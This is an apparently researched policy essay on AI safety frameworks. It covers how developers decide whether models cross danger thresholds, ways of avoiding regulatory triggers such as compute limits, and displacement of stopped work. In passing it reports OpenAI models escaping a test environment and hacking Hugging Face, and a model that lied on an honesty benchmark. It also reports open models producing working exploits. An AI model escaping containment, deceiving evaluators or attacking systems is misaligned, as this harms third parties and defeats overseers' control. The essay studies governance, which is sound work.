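Anthropic's judgement about the same model's biological weapons risk is closer to what Karnofsky worried about, because reaching the next threshold would have brought much heavier requirements. In one trial, people using Opus 4.6 did about twice as well on a creative biology task as those without it, though experts judged no single plan likely to succeed. In another, it helped experts slightly less than Opus 4.5 had, and it made errors that would have ruined the work. Anthropic ruled out that the model had reached the threshold but admitted that this was "less clear" than it would have liked, partly because it lacked access to information about the relevant attackers.

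OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for hacking. Critics read its framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level against a model acting on its own aims. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Gallagher notes that OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Fortune reported that the Midas Project doubted OpenAI could rule it out, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI had declared one threshold crossed but avoided the extra safeguards by treating an untested condition as unmet.

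An early judgement can also carry over to later models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and the model's *System Card* (2026) relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Reusing an assessment this way is a sensible way to save effort if the first assessment was sound.

### Missing and late reports

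Outsiders can most easily check whether a company has published what it promised. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, sets out risk tiers in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company promised to assess each new model in all four.

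OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The Midas Project alleges three breaches of the law. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. It published results under that framework, including a "Critical" rating for Astra's hacking ability. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, and in July OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment.

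OpenAI was probably not trying to avoid its own triggers, since it published its highest hacking rating at the same time. The missing tiers could be due to neglect, a legal view that the older reports were enough, or reluctance to grade the one risk the older framework leaves out. The penalty gives OpenAI little reason to be careful, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation and Gallagher puts the company's valuation at $730 billion.

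On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When asked about this, a spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher took this as a sign that the new Deep Think had been running on an unannounced model. In Google's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the company's early-warning level for hacking but not the threshold itself.

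xAI broke an explicit line in public. Its framework of August 2025, six months late by the company's own deadline, barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That is suspiciously close to the limit, but one score cannot tell us whether xAI improved the model's honesty or tuned it to pass. xAI measured the trigger and published the number, then decided that the rule did not cover the case.

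It is hard to define what counts as a late test across companies, because they have no common schedule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks differ in how often developers must test and in the size of their safety buffers.

### Thresholds that developers have declared

Several developers have announced that a model crossed a threshold, despite the pressure not to. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. By mid-2026 OpenAI was treating GPT-5.5 as "High" for both biology and hacking. Meta, which the Future of Life Institute graded D+ overall, declared that Muse Spark without safeguards met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and added protections before release.

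After these declarations, developers had to build and run filters, some of which also block legitimate customers, and critics had a public admission to quote. But in each case the developer considered its safeguards good enough, and the model went on sale. The worked example predicts this outcome when safeguards are affordable. We would also expect it if every developer were perfectly honest, since models reach lower thresholds before higher ones. OpenAI's August 2026 disclosure about Astra is a harder test, because OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at the "Critical" level.

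### Telling pressure from honest uncertainty

An honest assessor with unclear evidence will often write "not crossed", and so will one who is afraid of the consequences. Suppose that honest developers reach that verdict in 70% of unclear cases and pressured ones in 95%. If we begin by thinking a developer equally likely to be either, one such verdict raises the probability of pressure only from 50% to about 58%. It would take around ten in a row to pass 95%, and by then the developer may have rewritten its rule. (The numbers are invented, and successive verdicts on similar models are not really independent.)

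Even the people involved may not be able to tell whether an employee who reconsiders after a call from the policy team understood the question better or sensed which answer the company wanted. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic's follow-up put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

Better records would help to separate the two. The most useful is a decision rule written before the results come in, such as the number of positive answers that would count as a crossing. Anthropic had no such rule for its survey. The company could also keep the original answers and ask everyone the same follow-up questions. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the eleven employees who gave the convenient answer got no follow-up call, so any of them who had misread the threshold in the other direction were not corrected. METR also recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, a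 description of how much each person had used the model, and either an answer option for risks below 1% or a free choice of percentage.

For automated tests, the equivalent is a log of every set-up the testers tried, with the scores, time spent and dates. An outsider could compare the effort behind these tests with the effort behind the benchmarks the company advertises. If engineers spent weeks on a scaffold for a coding benchmark and an afternoon on one for the hacking test, the company would need to explain the difference. The dates would show whether a result arrived before or after the release, and whether the company knew of a worrying score when it published a reassuring one.

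The strongest evidence would come from comparing developers' past findings that a model had not crossed a danger threshold with what people later got the same model to do. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, including some models wrongly declared dangerous, while pressure would produce more mistaken findings that a model had not crossed the threshold. This comparison requires that old models remain available, that developers stated their confidence as a number, and that reviewers can publish what they find. METR reported no redactions to its review of Anthropic, but Anthropic had the right to veto publication, a right METR hopes to limit in future reviews.

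## Avoiding a trigger: evidence from other laws and from training compute

Too few AI companies have stop rules for anyone to measure how much avoidance the rules cause. But economists have measured how people behaved near the fixed thresholds in older laws, which applied to thousands of forest plots and most firms in France.

### Woodpeckers and early logging

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to kill a protected animal, and for decades officials and courts have read it as also banning damage to the animal's habitat. The ban covers a piece of land only if the species lives there. A landowner may not cut down pines where protected woodpeckers nest, but can legally avoid triggering the ban by felling the trees before any birds arrive.

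*Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested whether landowners in North Carolina destroyed habitat to keep the red-cockaded woodpecker off their land. The bird prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old and may fly up to 15 miles to find a new home. Federal guidelines from 1985 required an owner to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Setting aside 200 acres of mature pine could cost the owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber.

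Government foresters had surveyed the same 1,199 plots in 1984 and 1990. For each plot, Lueck and Michael counted the colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles, as a measure of how likely the owner was to end up with woodpeckers. They compared harvesting on plots with many colonies nearby to harvesting on plots with few, allowing for the age and value of the trees, the quality of the site, the type of pine and whether a timber company owned the land.

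A 50-year-old stand with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1% chance of being cut during the six years. With 171 colonies in that radius, the chance was 50.9%. Owners near many woodpeckers also cut their trees two and a half to three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think it more plausible that a few owners made large adjustments than that every owner made a small one. The average would fall by three years if one owner in ten switched from a 70-year cycle to a 40-year one.

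The 6.8 percentage point difference was large enough to matter for the woodpeckers. Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting in the Sandhills, the part of the state with the most woodpeckers, removed enough habitat for 21 to 67 colonies. Private land there held 84 colonies in the early 1980s.

The study compares different places, not the same place before and after the law, so other differences between the Sandhills and the rest of the region could explain part of the gap. The effect was also not statistically significant when the count covered only colonies within five miles. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of the closest plots already had birds, so their owners could not cut the trees. The law's net effect is unknown because nobody could estimate how much forest it saved by stopping owners who already had colonies from cutting.

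*Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimates that fear of restrictions brought land development forward by about a year, and that habitat parcels lost value when the government published its map of them. Lueck and Michael report that when North Carolina proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months. An AI law that gave a year's notice of a ban on large training runs might set off a similar rush to train before the ban began.

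The early cutting seems to have faded. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of it in data from the 1990s. By then the government had drafted rules that halved the acreage an owner had to protect, and in 1995 it introduced Safe Harbor agreements. According to News From The States, surveyors count the woodpeckers when an owner joins, and the owner must maintain that number but may remove the nesting trees of any additional birds after giving 60 days' notice. The timing is consistent with people avoiding a trigger less when its consequences are milder, though other things also changed in the 1990s.

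### Zero tolerance for carcinogens

The law most similar to a hard stop is the Delaney clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958. It bans any food additive that causes cancer in people or laboratory animals, however small the dose. Pesticides on raw food came under a more flexible standard, but when processing concentrated a residue, the clause applied and regulators could not weigh the pesticide's benefits against its risk. This happened with the fungicide benomyl in tomato products, according to *Regulating Pesticides in Food*, a 1987 report by the US National Research Council.

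The report is subtitled *The Delaney Paradox* because the clause could keep older, more dangerous pesticides in use by blocking safer new ones. Regulators had approved many older pesticides before anyone tested them thoroughly for cancer, and these stayed in use during the slow reviews, but a new pesticide had to pass modern tests first. As an invented example, suppose an old fungicide gives one person in 100,000 cancer and its replacement would give it to one in ten million. If the clause blocks the replacement, farmers keep using a product that is 100 times as dangerous. The committee recommended a single standard of negligible risk for old and new pesticides in both raw and processed food.

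The clause also became stricter without any change in its wording, because chemists became better at finding residues. Food with a residue of five parts per billion passes if the laboratory cannot detect less than 100 parts per billion. The same food fails once instruments can detect one part per billion, although the food is no more dangerous. Better animal tests had a similar effect because they identified more substances as carcinogens.

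Even the regulator tried to get around the rule. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency decided to ignore trivial risks under the Delaney Clause, but in 1992 a federal appeals court held, in a case about benomyl and three other pesticides, that the clause allowed no such exception. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996 and instead required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" from all of them. The new standard did not simply loosen the rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that disliked the result, wrote that the law saved a few chemicals but tightened the rules on many others and could drive more than half of agricultural pesticides off the market.

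An AI rule that allowed no detectable ability to help build a weapon would become stricter in the same way. As testers get better at drawing out a model's abilities, a model that passed in 2024 could fail in 2026 with no change to its weights. That would give its developer another reason to prefer weak tests.

### French firms with 49 employees

Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. A firm with 49 workers takes on all of these duties at once if it hires one more.

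Without a legal threshold, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. In France there is a bulge just below 50 employees and a shortage just above, a pattern economists call bunching. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost that would produce this pattern. They estimate that the rules cost employers the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would, and that the whole economy loses 3.4% of GDP if wages are slow to fall, or 1.3% if they adjust freely.

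A cost of 2.3% is far smaller than losing a product, yet it was enough to keep many firms small. Bunching is also a useful test because it doesn't depend on anyone admitting to avoidance. It requires only accurate figures for a large number of firms. But bunching alone doesn't show whether firms stayed small or just reported a smaller number, and that difference would matter for AI.

### Training compute as a trigger

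Several laws use training compute as a trigger because a company can estimate it before training begins, while nobody can be sure in advance what the model will be able to do. These laws count operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, as Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*.

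Neither threshold requires a developer to stop training or deployment. A company that crosses the European one must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents, and one that crosses the Californian one must meet SB 53's publication and reporting duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends this limited role, in which regulators use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look and then use evaluations to help decide which safeguards those models need. So a developer currently has less to gain by staying under a compute threshold than a landowner had by keeping woodpeckers away.

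If the lines did halt training, companies could stay below them in several ways, most obviously by using better training methods, which produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put dozens of tests on a single scale and estimated that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁶ in about seven months. After two years, a run of 10²⁶ operations would be equivalent to one of 3.6 × 10²⁷ today. A compute line therefore becomes looser as training methods improve, unlike the Delaney clause, which better science made stricter.

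A company could also move the work to a stage of training that the rule does not count. Models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they still scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were also almost identical after pretraining and scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

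In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), warning that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. California's compute threshold avoids this problem because it counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning as well as the first training run.

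Other ways to avoid a compute trigger are harder to block. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, or let a model use more computing power on each question after release. The count of training operations is also less exact than it looks. Chips do at least twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same time can produce very different totals. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), had to allow for this when he tried to work out how Anthropic trained its models.

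### Did Claude models stay under the line on purpose?

In the same article, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a clarification cited by backslashN, the total includes reinforcement learning. A suspicious reader might think Anthropic stayed below that figure to avoid regulation, as some French firms do by stopping at 49 employees.

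If Anthropic had been trying to stay under the threshold, we would expect its models to cluster just below it, because compute up to that point would bring no extra duties in California. Kaplan did not publish a total for each model, but he wrote that "in many cases they used considerably less". A company trying to build the most capable model it could without crossing the threshold would not leave so much compute unused.

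The timing is also weak evidence against avoidance. In March 2025, more than six months before California passed SB 53, Anthropic told a commentator that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. But the number was already familiar. Kumar and Manning describe a federal export rule of the time, the AI Diffusion Framework, that used 10²⁶ to decide which models to control. Anthropic also said in March 2025 that its future models would be much bigger, a plan it would have had to drop if it later decided to stay under the line.

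Anthropic seems unlikely to have gained much by keeping its smaller Opus models under 10²⁶. SB 53's main duties fall on the company, so a developer with even one model over that threshold must publish a safety framework. Nesov reads Kaplan's "most" as leaving room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶. If they did, keeping Opus below it would have saved Anthropic little paperwork. A model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would also still fall under the European rules.

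Kaplan's explanation is algorithmic progress, and the estimate by Ho and colleagues suggests that progress was fast enough. Something similar may be happening at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a note for METR, analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. From 2022 to early 2026, the models' prediction error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Better methods or larger training runs could explain this, and we cannot tell which from the loss figures alone.

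Algorithmic progress is the more likely explanation for Anthropic's totals, and nothing public suggests deliberate avoidance. But the evidence comes from Kaplan, an interested party who was arguing about how the industry should set limits, and outsiders could not check his figure. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Days before Kaplan's article, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put leading models at around 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Outsiders would have trouble telling if a company deliberately stayed below a threshold.

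A hard stop based on compute misses any capable model trained below the threshold, whether or not the developer meant to avoid the rule. It also catches more models as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concludes that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or keep raising their thresholds. But raising a threshold exempts more of the efficient models that Kaplan described.

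### How far the comparisons apply to AI

The woodpecker study had 1,199 plots, and the French study had data on the country's firms. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so even with perfect records it would be impossible to distinguish clustering just below a compute threshold from chance. But the small number makes direct monitoring easier, since a regulator could place staff inside a dozen companies, whereas it could hardly inspect every pine forest in North Carolina.

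A dangerous AI capability is easier to conceal than a firm's headcount or a woodpecker colony, because it stays hidden until someone tests for it. A French firm's employees appear on its payroll, and North Carolina had a database that recorded the position of every known woodpecker colony to within about a hundred feet. An owner who killed the birds risked prison, though Lueck and Michael knew of only two landowners prosecuted for it.

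A hard stop would cost a developer all the income from its model, which is proportionally far more than a 2.3% increase in a wage bill. Many landowners could avoid the trigger cheaply, because anyone growing pine purely for timber would normally cut it after 30 to 35 years anyway. Better algorithms similarly make it cheap to stay under a compute threshold. Honestly staying below a capability threshold costs more, since the developer may have to sell a weaker product, and this makes a weak test more tempting.

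Avoiding a trigger can serve a rule's purpose. A landowner who fells old pines to avoid a legal restriction destroys what the law was meant to protect, but a developer who stays below a biological-weapons threshold by leaving dangerous material out of the training data has done what the rule was meant to encourage. Avoidance does harm when the trigger is only a proxy for the danger, as compute is, and a company can lower the measure without lowering the danger.

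A rule can also miss a danger when no one is trying to avoid the rule. SB 53 did not cover the first serious escape of AI models from a test, in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This is some evidence that developers do not always want triggers they can avoid, although asking for a stricter law is easy.

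Firm lines sometimes work. Lueck and Michael (2004) found that the Endangered Species Act reduced logging in the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, where it protected the northern spotted owl. They attribute the contrast with North Carolina to the different incentives on public and private land. National forest managers do not own the timber, so they have little to gain from felling it before an owl arrives. AI developers are in the position of the private landowners, because they keep the revenue from their models.

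## Does restricted work move to less careful developers and countries?

Total risk can rise even if a developer fully obeys a stop, because someone the rule doesn't cover may take over the work. The effect on risk depends on how much of the work moves and how much more dangerous it is when others do it.

### When displacement outweighs the stop

Suppose a rule stops an amount of work W, and each unit of that work carries a risk r. A fraction d of the work moves to developers whom the rule does not bind, where each unit is k times as risky. The total risk from this work was Wr before the rule and is dkWr after it, so the rule raises the risk only when d × k is greater than 1.

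For example, if 30% of the work moves and the new developers are twice as risky, d × k is 0.6 and total risk falls by 40%. If 60% of the work moves to these developers, d × k is 1.2 and total risk rises by 20%. If the new developers are five times as risky, the stop raises total risk when more than a fifth of the work moves. If they are no riskier than the old ones, the stop cannot raise total risk, even if all the work moves.

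Only work that moves because of the stop counts towards d, so a model that a rival would have built anyway does not count, however dangerous it is.

The value of k depends on how capable the outside model is and how careful its developer is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users could carry out 100 attacks with the stopped model if it had no filters, and that its filters block 90. An outside model that is half as capable and has no filters allows 50. Successful attacks rise from 10 to 50, so k is 5. If the stopped model's filters had blocked only 50, k would be 1.

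Displacement is a stronger objection to hard stops than to conditional ones. Under a conditional regime, a developer has to stop only if its safeguards are inadequate, so its users lose little protection by going elsewhere. A hard stop also halts well-protected models, whose users may move to a developer with no protections.

### What can move

Users move fastest, since a programmer can often switch to another company's model by changing a setting. Staff and capital take longer, because people have to change jobs and investors have to find another company worth funding. Training runs are the hardest to move to another country, because they need a data centre with thousands of advanced chips and enough electricity to run them.

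A large customer may also put pressure on a developer that refuses work. According to CFG (2026), a European think tank, the US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A buyer willing to take that step has reason to look for another supplier.

Nobody can calculate d for an AI stop from a few episodes like this. Economists have better measurements of displacement in climate policy and stem-cell research.

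### Carbon leakage

When one country makes its factories pay for their carbon emissions, production may shift to countries that don't. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it by dividing the rise in emissions outside the scheme by the fall inside it. Because both figures are in tonnes of carbon, the ratio combines the amount of work that moves with how dirty it is in its new location. It corresponds to d × k, and a ratio above 100% would mean that the policy had increased total emissions.

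Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, pooled 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies of carbon leakage, the share of a region's emissions cuts that is offset by increases elsewhere. The estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. The average fell to 6% with border adjustments, which charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods.

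A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found a higher figure, an average of 27% across 25 modelling studies, with estimates from −8% to 90%. A negative ratio means that emissions also fell outside the scheme, for instance because cleaner technology spread. Even at 90%, the policy would slightly reduce total emissions, though the review cites one electricity study which suggested that extra coal exports and gas production might push the total above 100%.

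These are forecasts from models. Researchers who studied what firms actually did found little sign that carbon schemes had changed international trade, partly because the European Union gave its vulnerable industries free permits. But they found that China's pilot schemes drove investment to regions and countries without carbon trading, although the average price was only about $5 a tonne. French and German firms also shifted investment abroad, especially in industries that need less capital and can relocate easily.

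On that pattern, a stop on AI training would displace people and new investment before it displaced existing data centres. Some of the movement could also happen within one country. Chen and colleagues cite two modelling studies in which carbon schemes with a size threshold pushed production towards smaller firms that were exempt and polluted more. A rule that bound only the largest AI developers could push work towards smaller ones in the same way.

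The carbon averages probably understate how much work a hard stop would displace. A hard stop ends production instead of making it somewhat more expensive, as a carbon price does, so the developer has far more to gain by moving. k could also be much larger than it is for carbon. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but the danger of an AI model depends heavily on who controls it and what protections they use.

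### American stem-cell research after 2001

In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use newer lines with private or state money. This was much weaker than a ban, but it applied to one country while others continued the research, and its effects have been studied closely.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared papers citing 16 early stem-cell articles with papers citing 51 early articles on RNA interference, a gene-silencing technique that emerged at the same time but faced no such restriction. They estimate that American stem-cell output was 35% to 40% below what they would have expected. Relative to other countries, it was down 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

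Scientists at leading universities recovered almost completely, which Furman and colleagues attribute to other funding. Collaboration with researchers in less restrictive countries also helped. Most of the new state funding had not yet arrived when the recovery began.

We cannot tell from these figures how much work moved abroad. Suppose American and foreign laboratories each publish 100 papers a year. If American output falls to 70 and foreign output rises to 115, American output has dropped by 39% relative to foreign output, and half the lost work has moved abroad. The relative drop is also 39% if American output falls to 61 and foreign output stays at 100, but in that case no work has moved abroad.

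Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, are more doubtful that the policy reduced American research overall. They counted 1,847 stem-cell papers published by 2010 and found that American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference. Both teams found an early lag and a later recovery, so they disagree mainly about the size of the loss over the whole decade.

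Vakili and colleagues did find that research changed location, becoming concentrated in a few states that funded it, above all California and Massachusetts. American scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in other fields. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance made the field strategic to enter. A stop can therefore attract new competitors as well as send work to existing ones.

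The creation of new cell lines, which the policy targeted, moved more than the total suggests. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, who found that the American share of this research fell after 2001 while permissive countries gained. Similarly, a country that stops one dangerous kind of AI research could send that research abroad without changing its total AI output much.

Stricter laws had a larger effect on domestic research. Ten countries with tight restrictions, which typically made embryonic stem-cell research illegal, contributed 11% of papers in that field but 25% of papers on RNA interference. Permissive countries contributed 54% and 37%, respectively. This is good evidence that bans reduce research where they apply, but shares of a total cannot show how much of the missing research other countries did instead.

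The American dip was deepest for two or three years. A delay that long would matter far more in AI, where developers release new leading models every few months.

### Models that companies kept out of Europe

AI companies have sometimes responded to European rules by releasing products late in Europe or not at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. About 11% came out late or never in the EU, compared with 7% in the UK (Figueiredo, 2026). Most of the regulatory delays came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but warned that enforcing it might cause some.

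Companies can have reasons other than data protection rules for holding back a product, although the headline of *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) blames the rules. When Google, Apple and Meta delayed AI launches in Europe, they said they were being cautious about several regulations. According to CEPA, a think tank, many European policymakers suspected them of trying to make a political point.

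A developer that delays a European release still builds the same model in the same place and sells it elsewhere, so the rule changes only who can use the model. For European users, the nearest substitute might be another company's product or a model that anyone can download. In the data, roughly nine in ten releases reached the EU without delay, so these companies usually preferred complying to staying away.

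Companies also withhold models for reasons unrelated to regulation. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous in hackers' hands to release publicly and gave it to selected partners instead. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait three months longer than those partners for Mythos 5.

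A government that hosts a developer has much more reach than one that hosts only the developer's customers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to take Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable 5, offline worldwide, three days after Fable 5's release. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that officials cited a claimed jailbreak. European customers lost access too. Records of where those customers went while the models were offline would be the best available measure of d for users.

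### How far behind are the models that anyone can download?

Many users who lose access to a closed model, which only its developer can run, could switch to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. No regulator can recall the downloaded copies. Open-weight models are now only months behind the frontier, so switching to them carries more risk than it would if they were years behind.

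Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true lag behind the frontier could be longer.

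Other measurements of the gap between open models and the frontier vary with the test. Epoch AI has tracked the average gap on its own capabilities index since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on those with private questions than on those with public ones. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give estimates.

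| Source | What it compares | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Broad index, best open model | About 3 months |
| Raschka | Broad index, best American open model | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
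| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

A developer can tune a model to do well on public questions, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to real ability. The gap has also changed over time. AISI had measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In an older comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the open model Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 the open model DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o.

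The gap between open and closed models no longer matters for much everyday work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that both can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that open models reach longer tasks about four months later. An ordinary customer who lost access to a closed model could therefore switch to an open one, which makes d for users high.

The evidence on less careful developers is alarming but incomplete. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the safety group SaferAI gave it. Its successor, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Epoch AI put the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack.

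Refusal rates don't measure harm. Most people who switch models want help with code or letters, and they are no more dangerous afterwards. Would-be attackers could already use the open model, which never refused them. Stopping the closed model removes only the extra ability that its safeguards let them use.

The gap also delays risk. Suppose a stopped model has a dangerous ability that outside models will match three months later, and that d is 0.6 and k is 2, as in the example where the stop backfired. Without the stop, the model would add one unit of risk each month. With it, that ability adds no risk for three months and then 1.2 units a month. After a year the total is 10.8 units instead of 12, and the stop keeps total risk lower until the eighteenth month. If outside models take six months to catch up, the stop keeps total risk lower for three years.

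This calculation assumes that the stop does not change how fast the outsiders catch up. They might catch up faster if they gained customers and staff, or slower if they had been learning from the stopped model's answers.

Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that there is little point in debating whether to withhold a strong model when open ones are so close behind. That goes too far for hacking, where a head start of about six months gives defenders time to find and fix flaws. But it is a reasonable argument against a permanent stop by one company, since the benefit of the delay eventually runs out.

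### Can governments stop the work from moving?

Supporters of firm lines have several answers to the displacement argument, and the oldest is that rules set in large markets spread beyond them. A company that wants to sell in the EU may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to run two versions of its business. The GDPR had this effect, and *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies around the world still use its terminology. Similarly, firms covered by Tokyo's carbon scheme also cut emissions at sites outside it.

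So far the AI Act has had less influence outside the EU. In the same study of privacy policies, only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the Act explicitly. The Commission has since gained stronger powers, and from 2 August 2026 it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases to the public.

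A market's rules spread to other countries only if following them worldwide costs companies less than leaving the market. Suppose a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU. It would accept a worldwide rule that cost it 5% of its revenue, but it would leave Europe before giving up a model that brought in half. Privacy rules cost little enough to spread this way, but hard stops on a company's best model may cost too much. Market access also gives the EU little leverage over a developer that publishes its weights and earns nothing in Europe.

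The shortage of advanced chips is a better barrier to moving a training run. Nvidia designs most of these chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a few governments can influence where they go. The obvious alternatives to the United States also lack capacity. The US attracts $60–70 billion a year in AI venture investment, compared with $7–8 billion in the EU, and Europe has much less AI computing power (Euronews, 2026), so an American developer could not easily move its largest training runs there after a stop.

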